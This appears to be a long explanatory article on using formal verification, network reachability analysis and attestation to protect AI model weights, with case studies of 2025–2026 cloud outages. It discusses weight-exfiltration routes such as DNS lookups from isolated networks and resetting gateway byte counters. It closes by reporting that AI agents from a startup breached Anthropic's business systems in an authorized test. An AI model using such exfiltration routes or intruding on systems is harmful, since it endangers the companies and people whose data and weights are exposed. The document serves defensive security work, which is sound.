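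AWS customers can also use Reachability Analyzer, which checks whether a given source can reach a given destination. If it can't, the tool identifies the blocking component, according to Amazon Science. Network Access Analyzer lets customers specify which connections should or should not exist. In AWS's example, a customer requires that the development team's resources can't reach the finance team's. AWS says an analysis takes a few minutes. An AI company could similarly require that laptops can't reach training machines, but it should first find out whether the tool follows logins through a machine like the logging host.

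Companies that train partly in the cloud and partly on their own hardware need a network model that covers both. Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how to check paths between AWS and a company's own site, using configuration snapshots from both.

Amazon has recently applied this kind of analysis to partitions, the parts of a network that are supposed to stay separate. *Using mathematics to validate network configurations* (DaCosta, 2026) presents static analysis of deployed networks as a way to reduce the risk of sensitive data leaking from one partition to another. Static analysis examines the configuration without sending traffic. For a training cluster, the invariant would be that no path leads from the training partition to any other, except through approved points. Some risk remains even when the configuration is correct, because a faulty switch can fail to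 apply it.

### Microsoft's firewall and routing checks

Microsoft has used a tool called SecGuru to check Azure's firewalls since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019). *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. Engineers write contracts that state what traffic a firewall must allow or block, and the solver Z3 checks each contract against the firewall's rules. Checking a contract took about 0.3 seconds on real lists of 200 to 1,000 rules.

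SecGuru can also compare two versions of a rule list and describe the difference as ranges of addresses and ports. This took up to 3 seconds on real lists. The comparison can reveal that a rule is broader than it looks. Some routers don't remember which connections are open, so engineers let replies in with a rule that accepts any packet marked as part of an existing connection. SecGuru showed that one such rule accepted every valid type of TCP packet from any address, except the type that opens a connection.

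The most convincing result is the cleanup of an old list of more than 3,000 rules that controlled traffic between Azure and the internet. The list had grown for years, and updates often caused outages. The engineers wrote contracts only for the traffic they understood, checked every change against them, and added contracts as they learned more. They cut the list to under 1,000 rules without a major outage. Contracts also stopped several incorrect changes elsewhere, though Jayaraman and colleagues give no count.

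SecGuru checks one rule list at a time. To check whether traffic reaches its destination, Microsoft's engineers built a second tool, RCDC, which examines routers' forwarding tables. Azure's data centers have a regular structure in which each router has a fixed role. For instance, a router directly above a rack of servers might have to send packets for those servers down and all others up. If every router fulfils its role, every packet arrives, so RCDC can check each router separately instead of following trillions of paths. Microsoft Research reports that the tool checks hundreds of thousands of routers in minutes. RCDC has found configuration mistakes, software bugs, faulty hardware and errors that engineers introduced while troubleshooting. Microsoft Research's *Network Verification* (2012), a project page updated in 2025, reports more than 5 billion solver queries a day.

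This shortcut depends on the regular structure. Amazon Science's *How flat is replacing fat in AWS data center networks* describes how AWS is replacing tree-shaped networks with flatter ones wired partly at random. Such a network has no obvious "up" and "down", so its engineers would probably need different rules for each router, or a check of the whole network at once.

### Google's tests of the switches themselves

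A switch can have a correct forwarding table and still send packets to the wrong place. Google's engineers look for such faults with SwitchV, which Dak Albab, Dilorenzo and colleagues (2022) describe in *SwitchV*. They first write a model of the switch's intended behavior in P4, a language for describing how switches handle packets (and unrelated to P). The testing then works roughly as follows:

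1. The tool takes forwarding entries from a snapshot of the production network.
2. A solver finds packets that would trigger each entry.
3. The tool sends the packets through both a real switch and a simulation of the P4 model.
4. Any difference means that the switch or the model is wrong.

SwitchV also uses fuzzing. It had found 154 bugs by 2022, and engineers fixed most of them within two weeks. *P4 Based Automated Reasoning for the Networking Masses* (P4 Workshop, 2024) reports that Google has used the method for every role its switches play in data centers since 2020, and that fewer than five bugs had escaped it by 2024, though that figure can include only bugs that somebody noticed. Nagy and Kheradmand (2025) report a total of more than 300 bugs found, but warn that bugs that appear only in particular situations can still get past the tests.

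Unlike Tiros and SecGuru, which take the hardware for granted, SwitchV provides evidence about it, though only from tests.

### Checking changes before and after they go live

A proof about a network is valid only for the configuration the solver examined. Engineers can check each change before making it, as the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates does. Bridgewater worked with AWS to build a system on Tiros that deploys new network designs only after proving they have no paths for taking data out.

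Routing changes are harder to check in advance because routers calculate their forwarding tables by exchanging messages, so the new tables don't exist until the change is live. In *Fast BGP Simulation of Large Datacenters*, Lopes and Rybalchenko simulate this exchange from the configuration files. Tantsura (2022) describes another approach, apparently at Microsoft, in which engineers apply the change to an emulated copy of the network and Z3 checks the result.

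Checks run before deployment miss any change that bypasses them. Jayaraman and colleagues found that when a live firewall differed from its contracts, the cause was often an administrator debugging an urgent problem. Azure's monitoring system therefore collects device configurations at regular intervals and uses SecGuru to check any that have changed. As with AWS Config, a bad rule can stay in force until the next check.

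An AI company needs both kinds of check. *Why a network digital twin is the missing piece for AI-era operations* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that verifying changes in advance matters more now that AI agents have begun to make them. The checks should also cover changes made by network automation, which can spread one mistake to many devices.

### What is different about a training cluster

A training cluster often has at least three networks, and a proof about one does not cover the others. The ordinary network carries logins, logs and downloads. A separate high-speed fabric carries the collective operations between GPUs. A management network connects to a small controller in each server that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine.

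InfiniBand, a common type of fabric, has its own system of partitions. Each connection point holds a list of partition keys, and two points can exchange data only if they share a key and at least one is a full member of that partition. This rule is easy to write as a formula, but Tiros's published model covers AWS's virtual networks, not InfiniBand. There seems to be no published reachability proof for a training fabric.

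The model has to combine all three:

connect(x, y) = ordinary(x, y) or fabric(x, y) or management(x, y)

A storage server might belong to both the training partition and a partition for student interns' experiments. An intern who took over that server could reach the training machines over the fabric, even if the firewalls on the ordinary network were perfect.

Management networks should have their own contract. Slides on SecGuru from SIGCOMM, a networking conference, include a suitable one, which states that customers' machines can't reach the SSH port on any management device. For a training cluster, the contract should apply the same restriction to machines that run training code, so that an intruder on one of them can't take control of the rest.

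Outbound connections are the hardest part because a cluster is difficult to use without them. Engineers want to download software, send logs and copy checkpoints to remote storage. They often approve these connections by domain name, but AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* includes domain lists among the firewall rules that the tool doesn't support. The analysis therefore leaves out the rules that determine which domains the cluster may contact.

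Data can also leave a network that has no route to the internet. Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, found that machines in such a network on AWS could still look up public domain names, and that these lookups can carry data out unless a firewall blocks them. One of the sample contracts in the SIGCOMM slides requires that customers' machines be able to reach the name servers, so a network could leak data this way while satisfying its contracts.

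Similarly, a network rule that lets the cluster reach S3 doesn't distinguish the company's bucket from a thief's, because the packet's address and port don't include the bucket's name. The company also needs a policy on that connection that lists the buckets the cluster may use.

### Limiting how much can leave

Reachability analysis doesn't distinguish a path that can carry a few log messages a day from one that can carry the whole model. The difference matters because bandwidth determines how long it takes to steal the weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is about 2 terabytes without the optimizer state, which a thief doesn't need. Copying it takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the company limits outbound data to 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 200 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Compression would shorten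 both times.

Tiros can't express such a limit, because its formulas describe one packet at a time. The specification needs a variable that counts what has already left:

bytes sent outside in the past 24 hours ≤ limit

The count has to include every outbound path, or a thief could use up the allowance on each one. It should leave out copies to the company's own storage, because a single 14-terabyte checkpoint would exceed the limit. The company must then also limit what leaves that storage.

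Engineers could use TLA+ or P to model the gateways that enforce the limit. If a gateway keeps its count only in memory, a model checker might well find that a restart sets the count back to zero, much as a restarted coordinator could reuse an old attempt number. A thief who can crash the gateway could then use the full allowance again after every restart.

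## Cloud outages that formal methods did not prevent

AWS, Google and Microsoft all use formal methods, and all three had major outages in 2025. Each outage began in automation that configures or controls access to a service, and training clusters depend on the same kind of automation. The companies' incident reports are detailed enough to consider which checks could have caught the faults.

### How AWS deleted DynamoDB's address

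Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, the entry for the Northern Virginia region became empty, so programs could no longer open connections to the database there. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the empty entry to a race condition between two copies of the same program.

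A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers (machines that distribute incoming requests) and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans to Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

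The Enactors use a lock to take turns. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave a talk on the outage, transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He explained that one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. With made-up plan numbers, the race went like this:

| | Event | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor takes plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use | 109 |
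| 2 | The slow Enactor keeps missing the lock while the others apply newer plans | 144 |
| 3 | A fast Enactor applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 4 | The slow Enactor gets the lock and applies plan 110, relying on its old check | 110 |
| 5 | The fast Enactor deletes all plans much older than 145 | 110, now deleted |

The broken invariant is that the plan in use always exists. The Enactor could preserve it by repeating the age check in the same transaction that applies the plan. The cleanup could instead skip the plan in use, but this would work only if no other Enactor can switch plans between the cleanup's check and the deletion.

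The next plan should have repaired the damage within minutes, but each update also saved a pointer to the plan it replaced so that engineers could roll back. The replaced plan no longer existed, so the pointer had no target and the whole update failed. This violated the liveness property that the system eventually applies a newer plan. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that every mechanism involved, including the spare Enactors and the rollback pointer, had been added by the engineers to make the system more reliable.

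Engineers had to repair the entry by hand, and many of their recovery tools needed a working Enactor. They restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40 as old DNS answers expired.

EC2, which rents out virtual machines, took much longer to recover. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

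New virtual machines then started without network connections because a backlog of network settings had built up. Health checks failed on these machines, so the load balancing service removed working capacity. EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS repair. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up throughout. A training job on them could have continued but might not have been able to replace a failed machine.

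### Modeling the race afterwards

On October 30, Younas (2025) published a model of the AWS DNS race for the model checker Spin. A MongoDB researcher who blogs as muratbuffalo had ChatGPT translate it into TLA+ (*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, 2025). The translation treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as a single step, so the race could not occur. After he split that step into receiving the plan, applying it and cleaning up, the model allowed a sequence of steps that deletes the plan in use.

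He knew where to split the step because AWS had already described the race. An engineer who wrote the single-step version before the outage would have seen it pass and might not have refined it further. The model also reproduces only half of the failure. In the model, the next plan replaces the deleted one, but the real Enactors got stuck.

AWS had no formal model of this automation, although DynamoDB's engineers had specified its replication protocol in TLA+ years earlier. After the outage they wrote a TLA+ model to check their fix, and Howard said it showed that the original design was correct. Later changes to the code had introduced the race. A model written at the start would have passed its checks, and would have helped only if someone had updated it or compared it with the code.

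Engineers could have missed this bug in several ways even with TLA+, the most basic being never to model the component. They tend to model what they already consider difficult, such as replication, and code that updates DNS records looks like routine administration. Howard described this code in hindsight as a consensus algorithm, because several machines had to agree on one current plan.

### Google's blank policy fields

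Google Cloud's Service Control program checks whether requests are authorized and within their quotas. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on how it failed. On May 29, 2025, Google added a quota check and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because no policy used the new code yet.

On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields was inserted into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, its code referred to a value that didn't exist and it crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted.

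Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from. The copies were not programmed to wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying, as they should have been. That region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

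According to Google (2025), the outage lasted three hours in total and affected dozens of cloud products, along with Gmail, Calendar and Meet. Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began because its status page was also down.

Model checking the design would probably not have found this bug, because a design model is unlikely to include how one line of code handles a missing value. Property-based testing suits this bug much better. The property to test is that Service Control returns a decision for every policy the database can hold, and a generator that sometimes leaves fields blank would soon produce a policy that violates it. Cedar's engineers proved a similar property for the rules their validator accepts.

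The rollout design was also flawed, because Google released code gradually but the data that activated it everywhere at once. An invariant could forbid this by requiring that one region use a policy safely for some time before a second region receives it.

### Azure's last known good configuration

Azure Front Door is a global network of servers that receive traffic for websites and pass it on. It failed from 15:41 UTC on October 29, 2025, until 00:05 the next day, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

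Microsoft's engineers Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, give this sequence:

1. Two versions of the control software handled a series of customer configuration changes and together produced incompatible data.
2. The data went out to servers in stages. Each stage passed its health checks, because the servers had not yet cleaned up their old configuration.
3. After the last stage, the rollout system saved the new configuration as the "last known good" one, for use in emergencies.
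4. The delayed cleanup then triggered a bug in the code that tracks which data is still in use, and servers around the world crashed.

Microsoft first said that a software defect let the change bypass its safety checks, but according to the later account, the change passed them. In a smaller outage on October 9, engineers had bypassed the protection manually.

Recovery was slow because a crash of the main process took down the whole server, which then had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations. That took about four and a half hours. Microsoft also blocked customers' configuration changes until November 5 while it added safeguards.

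The invariant is that servers have finished processing the "last known good" configuration without a crash. SCOUT's second round of tests for checkpoints has the same purpose. Microsoft's engineers now make servers finish all configuration work before a stage can pass. They also planned a separate process on each server, Food Taster, that would load every new configuration first and handle no customer traffic.

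### Sorting the causes

There seems to be no public formal model of the Google or Azure failure. Each of the three outages combined several kinds of fault:

| Cause | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure Front Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component without a formal model | DNS automation | None mentioned in the report | None mentioned in the report |
| Design flaw | One update could block all later ones | Policies reached every region in seconds | The backup was updated too early |
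| Coding error | Later changes introduced the race | No handling of blank fields | Errors in generating and cleaning up configurations |
| Bad input data | None; the plan was valid but old | Blank policy fields | Incompatible configuration data |
| Overload | Lease renewals in EC2 | Restarts in us-central1 | Not a reported cause |

The labels are partly a matter of judgment. The AWS race is labeled a coding error because Howard said the original design was sound, but an outsider reading AWS's report would probably call it a design flaw. Model checking is good at finding races and blocked updates, and random testing is good at finding mishandled input, but neither helps much with overload.

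These outages also can't show how well formal methods work overall, because nobody outside a company like AWS would know if TLA+ had prevented an outage there.

### Why a service stays down

In a metastable failure, a system stays down after the trigger is gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. A client that gets no answer within a second retries, up to twice. The service still processes requests that clients have given up on.

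If the service freezes for two seconds, about 1,800 requests are waiting when it resumes, so new ones wait for more than a second. Clients then make all three attempts, and the service receives 1,800 requests a second. It works at full speed, and every answer arrives too late. With *D* for normal demand, *C* for capacity and *r* for the number of attempts:

```
can stay healthy   if   D < C
can stay stuck     if   r × D > C
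```

At 600 requests a second both conditions hold, so which state the service is in depends on its recent history. To restore normal service, engineers must cut demand below 333 requests a second, far below what it normally handles.

EC2's lease renewals fit this description. DynamoDB was healthy again at 2:25 a.m., but the leases recovered only after engineers reduced the load. Engineers also limited restarts in us-central1, so nobody knows whether that region would have recovered without help. Azure's recovery was slow simply because each server had a lot to load.

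Safety checks miss this failure because a stuck service loses no data and gives no wrong answers. A liveness property such as "the service eventually answers every request" can also hold, because late answers count. An engineer could instead require that the client eventually gets an answer before its timeout. But an ordinary TLA+ model has no clock, so a timeout can happen at any moment, and TLC will report a run in which the timeout always comes first, even for a healthy service. The engineer would probably rule out such runs with a fairness assumption, which would also remove the real failure from the model.

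### Simulation and hazard analysis

Discrete-event simulation adds the missing timing. The simulator keeps a list of future events, such as arrivals and timeouts, each with a time. It jumps to the next event, updates the system's state and adds any new events that result. Repeated runs with random delays can estimate how often the service gets stuck and how far engineers must cut the load for it to recover.

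Brooker and Desai report that AWS builds custom simulators and also reuses its TLA+ and P models for this purpose. For example, adding probabilities to TLC lets engineers estimate the spread of response times. The accuracy of the results depends on the assumed delays and loads, and Brooker and Desai describe the tools as immature and this kind of modeling as expensive. AWS's report on the outage doesn't mention any earlier simulation of lease renewal. The fixes AWS planned were to add a new set of tests for lease recovery and to limit incoming work, based on queue length, in the system that sends out network settings.

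Simulation still requires someone to pick the right component. A hazard analysis called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which engineers at Google also use, can help with that choice. Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* explains the method and applies it to the DNS automation:

1. Name the states to avoid, such as a bad DNS plan in use.
2. Draw which programs control what, and what information they get back.
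3. For each command, ask how it could cause harm by being absent, wrong, badly timed, of the wrong duration or of the wrong size.
4. Ask how each of these could happen, even with every part working as designed.

Deleting a plan that is in use is clearly harmful. Step 4 then shows that an Enactor doesn't seem to check which plan is in use before deleting one. The analysis also raised the question of why an Enactor might fail to apply a plan when none is in use, which is roughly how the real system got stuck.

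The blog's author thinks the exercise would take about two hours. But he did it after the outage, reconstructed the system partly from AWS's timeline, and skipped lines of questioning that he knew would lead nowhere. The analysis also produced several other possible problems, and nobody outside AWS can say how many are real. So this is weak evidence that STPA would have prevented the outage. It seems more justified to use STPA to decide what to model. A team could spend an afternoon using it to identify the programs that can do the most damage, then model those.

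### Incidents in 2026

The 2026 reports describe similar problems, including one in a service that runs AI models. On September 29, Azure OpenAI Service and related services in the Sweden Central region had errors and delays for almost six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). A routine update emptied some caches at a busy time, and traffic to a supporting service rose to about 20 times normal. Copies of that service ran out of network connections and could no longer reach their database. Their health checks required a database connection, so the automation restarted them, leaving fewer copies to handle the load. Adding computing resources did not solve the problem. Engineers removed the database from the health check at 15:40 UTC, and the service had recovered by 15:58.

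The next day a temporary hold on updates to Azure's network gateways expired, and many updates resumed within a short time. Some gateways counted as healthy before they had loaded their settings, so the automation went on to restart their backups, and some customers lost both.

In October, a Google data center in the UK lost power because of a small error in logic. Google Cloud (2026) explains that the controller for the backup generators looked for voltage on two power lines. Line A had failed. Line B had voltage, but engineers had disconnected it for repairs. The controller should have used the second of these conditions:

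```
Actual:    start if   not (A live or B live)
Correct:   start if   not ((A live and A connected) or
                           (B live and B connected))
```

An SMT solver would find the difference at once. The backup controller ran the same logic as the main one and produced the same error. The power failure disrupted Google's services in the region for just over six hours.

Overload had also spread through us-west1, one of Google's US regions, on August 20. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) reports that scheduled fiber maintenance unexpectedly cut network capacity between data centers there, and that the automation for rerouting traffic did not redistribute it properly. The network became congested, and retries added to the load. Engineers moved traffic away, restored the capacity, and brought traffic back in stages. The disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes.

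### Automation that restarts and drains training clusters

The DynamoDB race could happen in a training run almost unchanged. Suppose the loss rises at step 5,000 and a monitor sends the run back to the checkpoint at step 4,000. A cleanup job that deletes checkpoints much older than the newest one may then delete the step 4,000 checkpoint while the workers are loading it. The deletion rule in the earlier reference model would allow this, because newer published checkpoints exist. That rule is safe only if restarts always load the newest checkpoint. If a run can restart from an older one, the system also needs an invariant that the cleanup job never deletes a checkpoint that a run has chosen to load. As with the DNS plans, the system has to choose a checkpoint and protect it from deletion in a single step.

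Restarts can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose two jobs with 14-terabyte checkpoints share storage that delivers 200 gigabytes a second, and the automation restarts any job that has not loaded within 120 seconds. One job alone loads in 70 seconds. If a network fault stops both jobs, they reload together at half speed, and each needs 140 seconds. Both time out and restart, and the cycle continues long after the network has recovered. Starting the second job 30 seconds after the first would let each finish in 110 seconds. A TLA+ model without a clock could easily pass its liveness check here, but a short simulation would show the problem.

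The Azure OpenAI incident suggests a rule for health checks on training machines. If a machine can't reach shared storage, the fault may be in the storage, and restarting every machine that reports it will make the overload worse. The check should test only what a restart can repair. AWS is limiting how much capacity its load balancing service can remove automatically, and a tool that drains training machines (moves work off them and takes them out of use) could have a similar limit. This is an ordinary invariant, which TLC could check against delayed messages and multiple copies of the tool:

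```
machines drained automatically in the past hour ≤ limit
```

A simple count is not always enough, because with in-memory checkpoints like those in *TierCheck*, draining two neighboring machines at once could destroy both copies of recent state, just as the gateway updates took down both gateways in a pair. The tool should wait until the first machine's state is stored elsewhere before it drains the second.

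Google plans to repair Service Control by making it "fail open", so that requests still go through if one of its checks breaks. That is sensible for a quota check, but if the broken check decides who may read model weights, Google should refuse the request and accept that some training jobs will stop.

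## Proofs as evidence for auditors of weight security

An AI company may have to convince a regulator, an insurer or a government customer, who usually rely on an auditor, that its weights are secure. *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026) quotes Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, as saying that customers need to know whether their data is accessible and whether they can prove it. He says the question seems simple but is very hard to answer in a complex distributed system.

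### What an auditor gets today

An auditor reads the company's policies, interviews staff, inspects a sample of settings, and looks through logs for signs that the controls worked. Sampling often misses rare mistakes. That may be acceptable for expense claims, but a thief needs only one bad access policy. Suppose a company has 10,000 access policies and ten of them expose a checkpoint. An auditor who inspects 60 at random has about a 6% chance of picking any of the ten. If all 60 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the policies are wrong.

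A formal result covers every case within a stated model. Zelkova could check all 10,000 policies, and it would flag all ten if the approved sets were right and no check timed out. But the result applies to one configuration at one moment, and many audits cover six months or a year, so the auditor still needs logs to confirm that the check ran after every change and that somebody fixed each failure.

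### Where auditors already accept formal results

AWS has used automated checks in its own audits. In *Continuous Compliance* (2020), Kellogg, Schäf and colleagues describe tools that check source code for five common requirements, such as using long enough encryption keys and keeping passwords out of the code. They ran the tools on more than 68 million lines of code at AWS, and auditors accepted the output as evidence. These properties are much simpler than "only two roles can obtain the weights", but auditors had previously checked them by reading code.

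Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels, and the highest requires formal verification of the design. In aviation, a supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis in place of some tests. SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cloud customers see far more often, don't require proofs, so the value of a proof in those audits depends on the individual auditor. There seems to be no standard for weight security that explains how an auditor should treat a proof.

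### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The most ambitious proof a cloud provider has offered its customers is about the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines. If one virtual machine holds model weights, the hypervisor must stop the others from reading them.

AWS's hypervisor also contains device drivers and business logic, which would make a proof very difficult. Its engineers therefore moved the code that enforces isolation into a small program called the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and how much memory each gets, but it can access a customer's data only through requests to the engine, which checks each one. The engine runs on all servers with Graviton5, AWS's newest general-purpose processor.

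The main security theorem is a form of noninterference. Let *s* ≈ *t* mean that an observer can't tell state *s* from state *t*. The property is then

if *s* ≈ *t*, then *step*(*s*) ≈ *step*(*t*)

for every step the system can take. Imagine two servers that are identical except for the weights in one customer's memory. Another customer can't tell them apart at the start, and if the property holds, no sequence of steps will change that. Suppose the engine gave a closed machine's memory to a new customer without erasing it. The new customer could read the old contents and tell the two servers apart, so the proof would fail. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the erasing of memory as an example of what the theorem guarantees.

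AWS also proved that one virtual machine's operations can't alter another's private data, and that the verified code meets its specification and always finishes without runtime errors or memory bugs. The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust, whose meaning they precisely defined in the proof assistant Isabelle. The models and proofs total about 330,000 lines.

AWS used other tools, including Iris and Verus, for the locks and barriers that coordinate the server's processors, according to Mulligan (2025) in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues explain in *Verus* that programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust itself and an SMT solver checks them. Parno (2026), in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, confirms that Amazon uses Verus on key components of the engine. AWS also applies lighter methods to the engine, including property-based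 testing and the bounded model checker Kani.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, it covers only the core calls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at a theorem-proving conference in 2026, also include power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. They list the management of PCI devices as future work. This gap matters for AI because GPUs normally connect to a server as PCI devices. Graviton5 is also not an AI accelerator, and the published proof doesn't cover the GPU servers on which most companies would train or serve a large model.

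The theorems also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Rust programs normally use at least part of the language's standard library, which contains a lot of "unsafe" code that the compiler can't fully check. Cook, Delmas and colleagues report in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* that developers had relied on testing for this code, and they describe a large project to verify it. An auditor should ask which parts of the library the engine uses.

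Another customer might also learn secrets indirectly, from how long an operation takes or what it leaves in a shared cache. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a defense based on careful design, such as limiting which resources customers share. An auditor should treat the claim that this defense works as separate from the theorem. The theorem also permits approved flows of information out of a virtual machine, and an auditor should read the list of these flows as closely as the theorem.

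Outsiders can read AWS's white paper and use the general proof library, which is open source. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Until it does, an auditor has to trust AWS's claim that the 330,000 lines prove what the white paper describes. By contrast, anyone can download the proofs about Cedar's model and rerun them.

### Showing that the verified version is running

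An auditor also needs to know that a machine is running the program that engineers verified. Remote attestation provides evidence of this:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads and records the hash in a protected chip.
2. A verifier elsewhere sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the hash with an approved list.

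The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old answer. A company can encrypt its weights and put the decryption key behind this check:

release the key = (the signature is valid) and (the random number matches) and (the hash is approved)

Someone who copied the encrypted file would then need an approved machine to read it. However, a hash only identifies software, so a server with a serious bug still passes if its hash is on the list. To link attestation to a proof, an auditor should compile the verified source code and confirm that the result has the approved hash. This requires access to the source and a build process that gives the same output every time.

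AWS customers can attest the software inside their own virtual machines with a feature called NitroTPM. For the isolation engine underneath, they seem to depend on AWS's promise that its servers run only tested and signed software. The security firm NCC Group examined that promise in a design review that AWS commissioned in late 2022. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says the firm affirmed all of AWS's claims, but the review took place before the engine existed.

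A verifier has to trust more parties when a system uses GPUs. Nvidia's protected mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), so the verifier needs evidence about both chips. The security company CENSUS tested this arrangement on Google Cloud machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. The basic attestation steps worked, but they depended on firmware that outsiders could not verify and on signatures controlled by the vendors. AWS's new Nitro Sandboxes can withhold keys until attestation succeeds, but they can't give a program direct access to a GPU, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

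### RAND's security levels

How much evidence is enough depends on the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND define five security levels by whom a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
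| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Auditors' samples become less useful against more capable attackers, but those attackers can also bribe an employee or tamper with hardware, which a proof about policies would not reveal.

AI companies have made commitments that resemble these levels. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it listed more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. The standard is not meant to protect against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends RAND levels for models according to their dangerous capabilities.

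Regulators have mostly asked companies to state their security goals and describe their protections. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. California's SB 53, passed that September, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither requires a formal proof.

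### An assurance argument for two roles

An assurance argument breaks a claim into steps and gives the evidence for each. Suppose the company with the `weights` bucket tells its auditor that only `model-train` and `model-serve` can obtain the weights, and that it serves the model from GPU machines on AWS. Its argument might look like this:

| | Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | These are the right two roles | Assumed | Managers and engineers confirm it |
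| 2 | The policies let no other role read the bucket | Proved | Solver check of the policies |
| 3 | AWS's authorization engine follows the policies | Tested | AWS's comparisons against 10<sup>15</sup> production samples |
| 4 | Only named administrators can assume either role or change the policies | Proved | Solver checks of every pair of roles and of administrative actions |
| 5 | The administrators don't abuse that power | Assumed | Two-person approval, logs |
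| 6 | The two roles can write only to approved storage | Proved | Solver check of write permissions |
| 7 | The network configuration lets only approved machines reach the serving machines | Proved | Reachability analysis |
| 8 | The serving machines run approved software | Attested | Signed hashes |
| 9 | That software never sends out the weights | Tested | Code review, attempted break-ins |
| 10 | Neither AWS nor its other customers can read the machines' memory | Assumed | AWS's design, contract and outside review |
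| 11 | Only the intended people and programs have the roles' credentials | Assumed | Interviews, logs |
| 12 | The hardware, compilers and solvers work correctly | Assumed | Vendors' records |

The figure for step 3 comes from AWS's *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2024), which describes comparisons made before AWS deployed the engine. AWS also formally verified the engine, so an auditor who could inspect that proof might mark the step as partly proved.

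On step 10, AWSInsider (2024) lists AWS's goal that the infrastructure operator must be unable to access customers' weights. AWS applies its protections to GPU machines too, but the claim that operators have no access is about the design, and the isolation proof doesn't yet support it on GPU machines.

The claim depends on all 12 steps. If the auditor is 95% sure of each one and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 54%. If proofs make four of them certain, the chance rises to 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. Raising the other eight to 99% would bring it to about 92%. These percentages are invented, and real failures often have a common cause, but a company that has proved the four easiest steps should work on the others next.

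### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' sales, human resources and IT software. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic, whose disclosure program allowed such testing, confirmed limited access but said Cathedral had not reached its source code or model weights.

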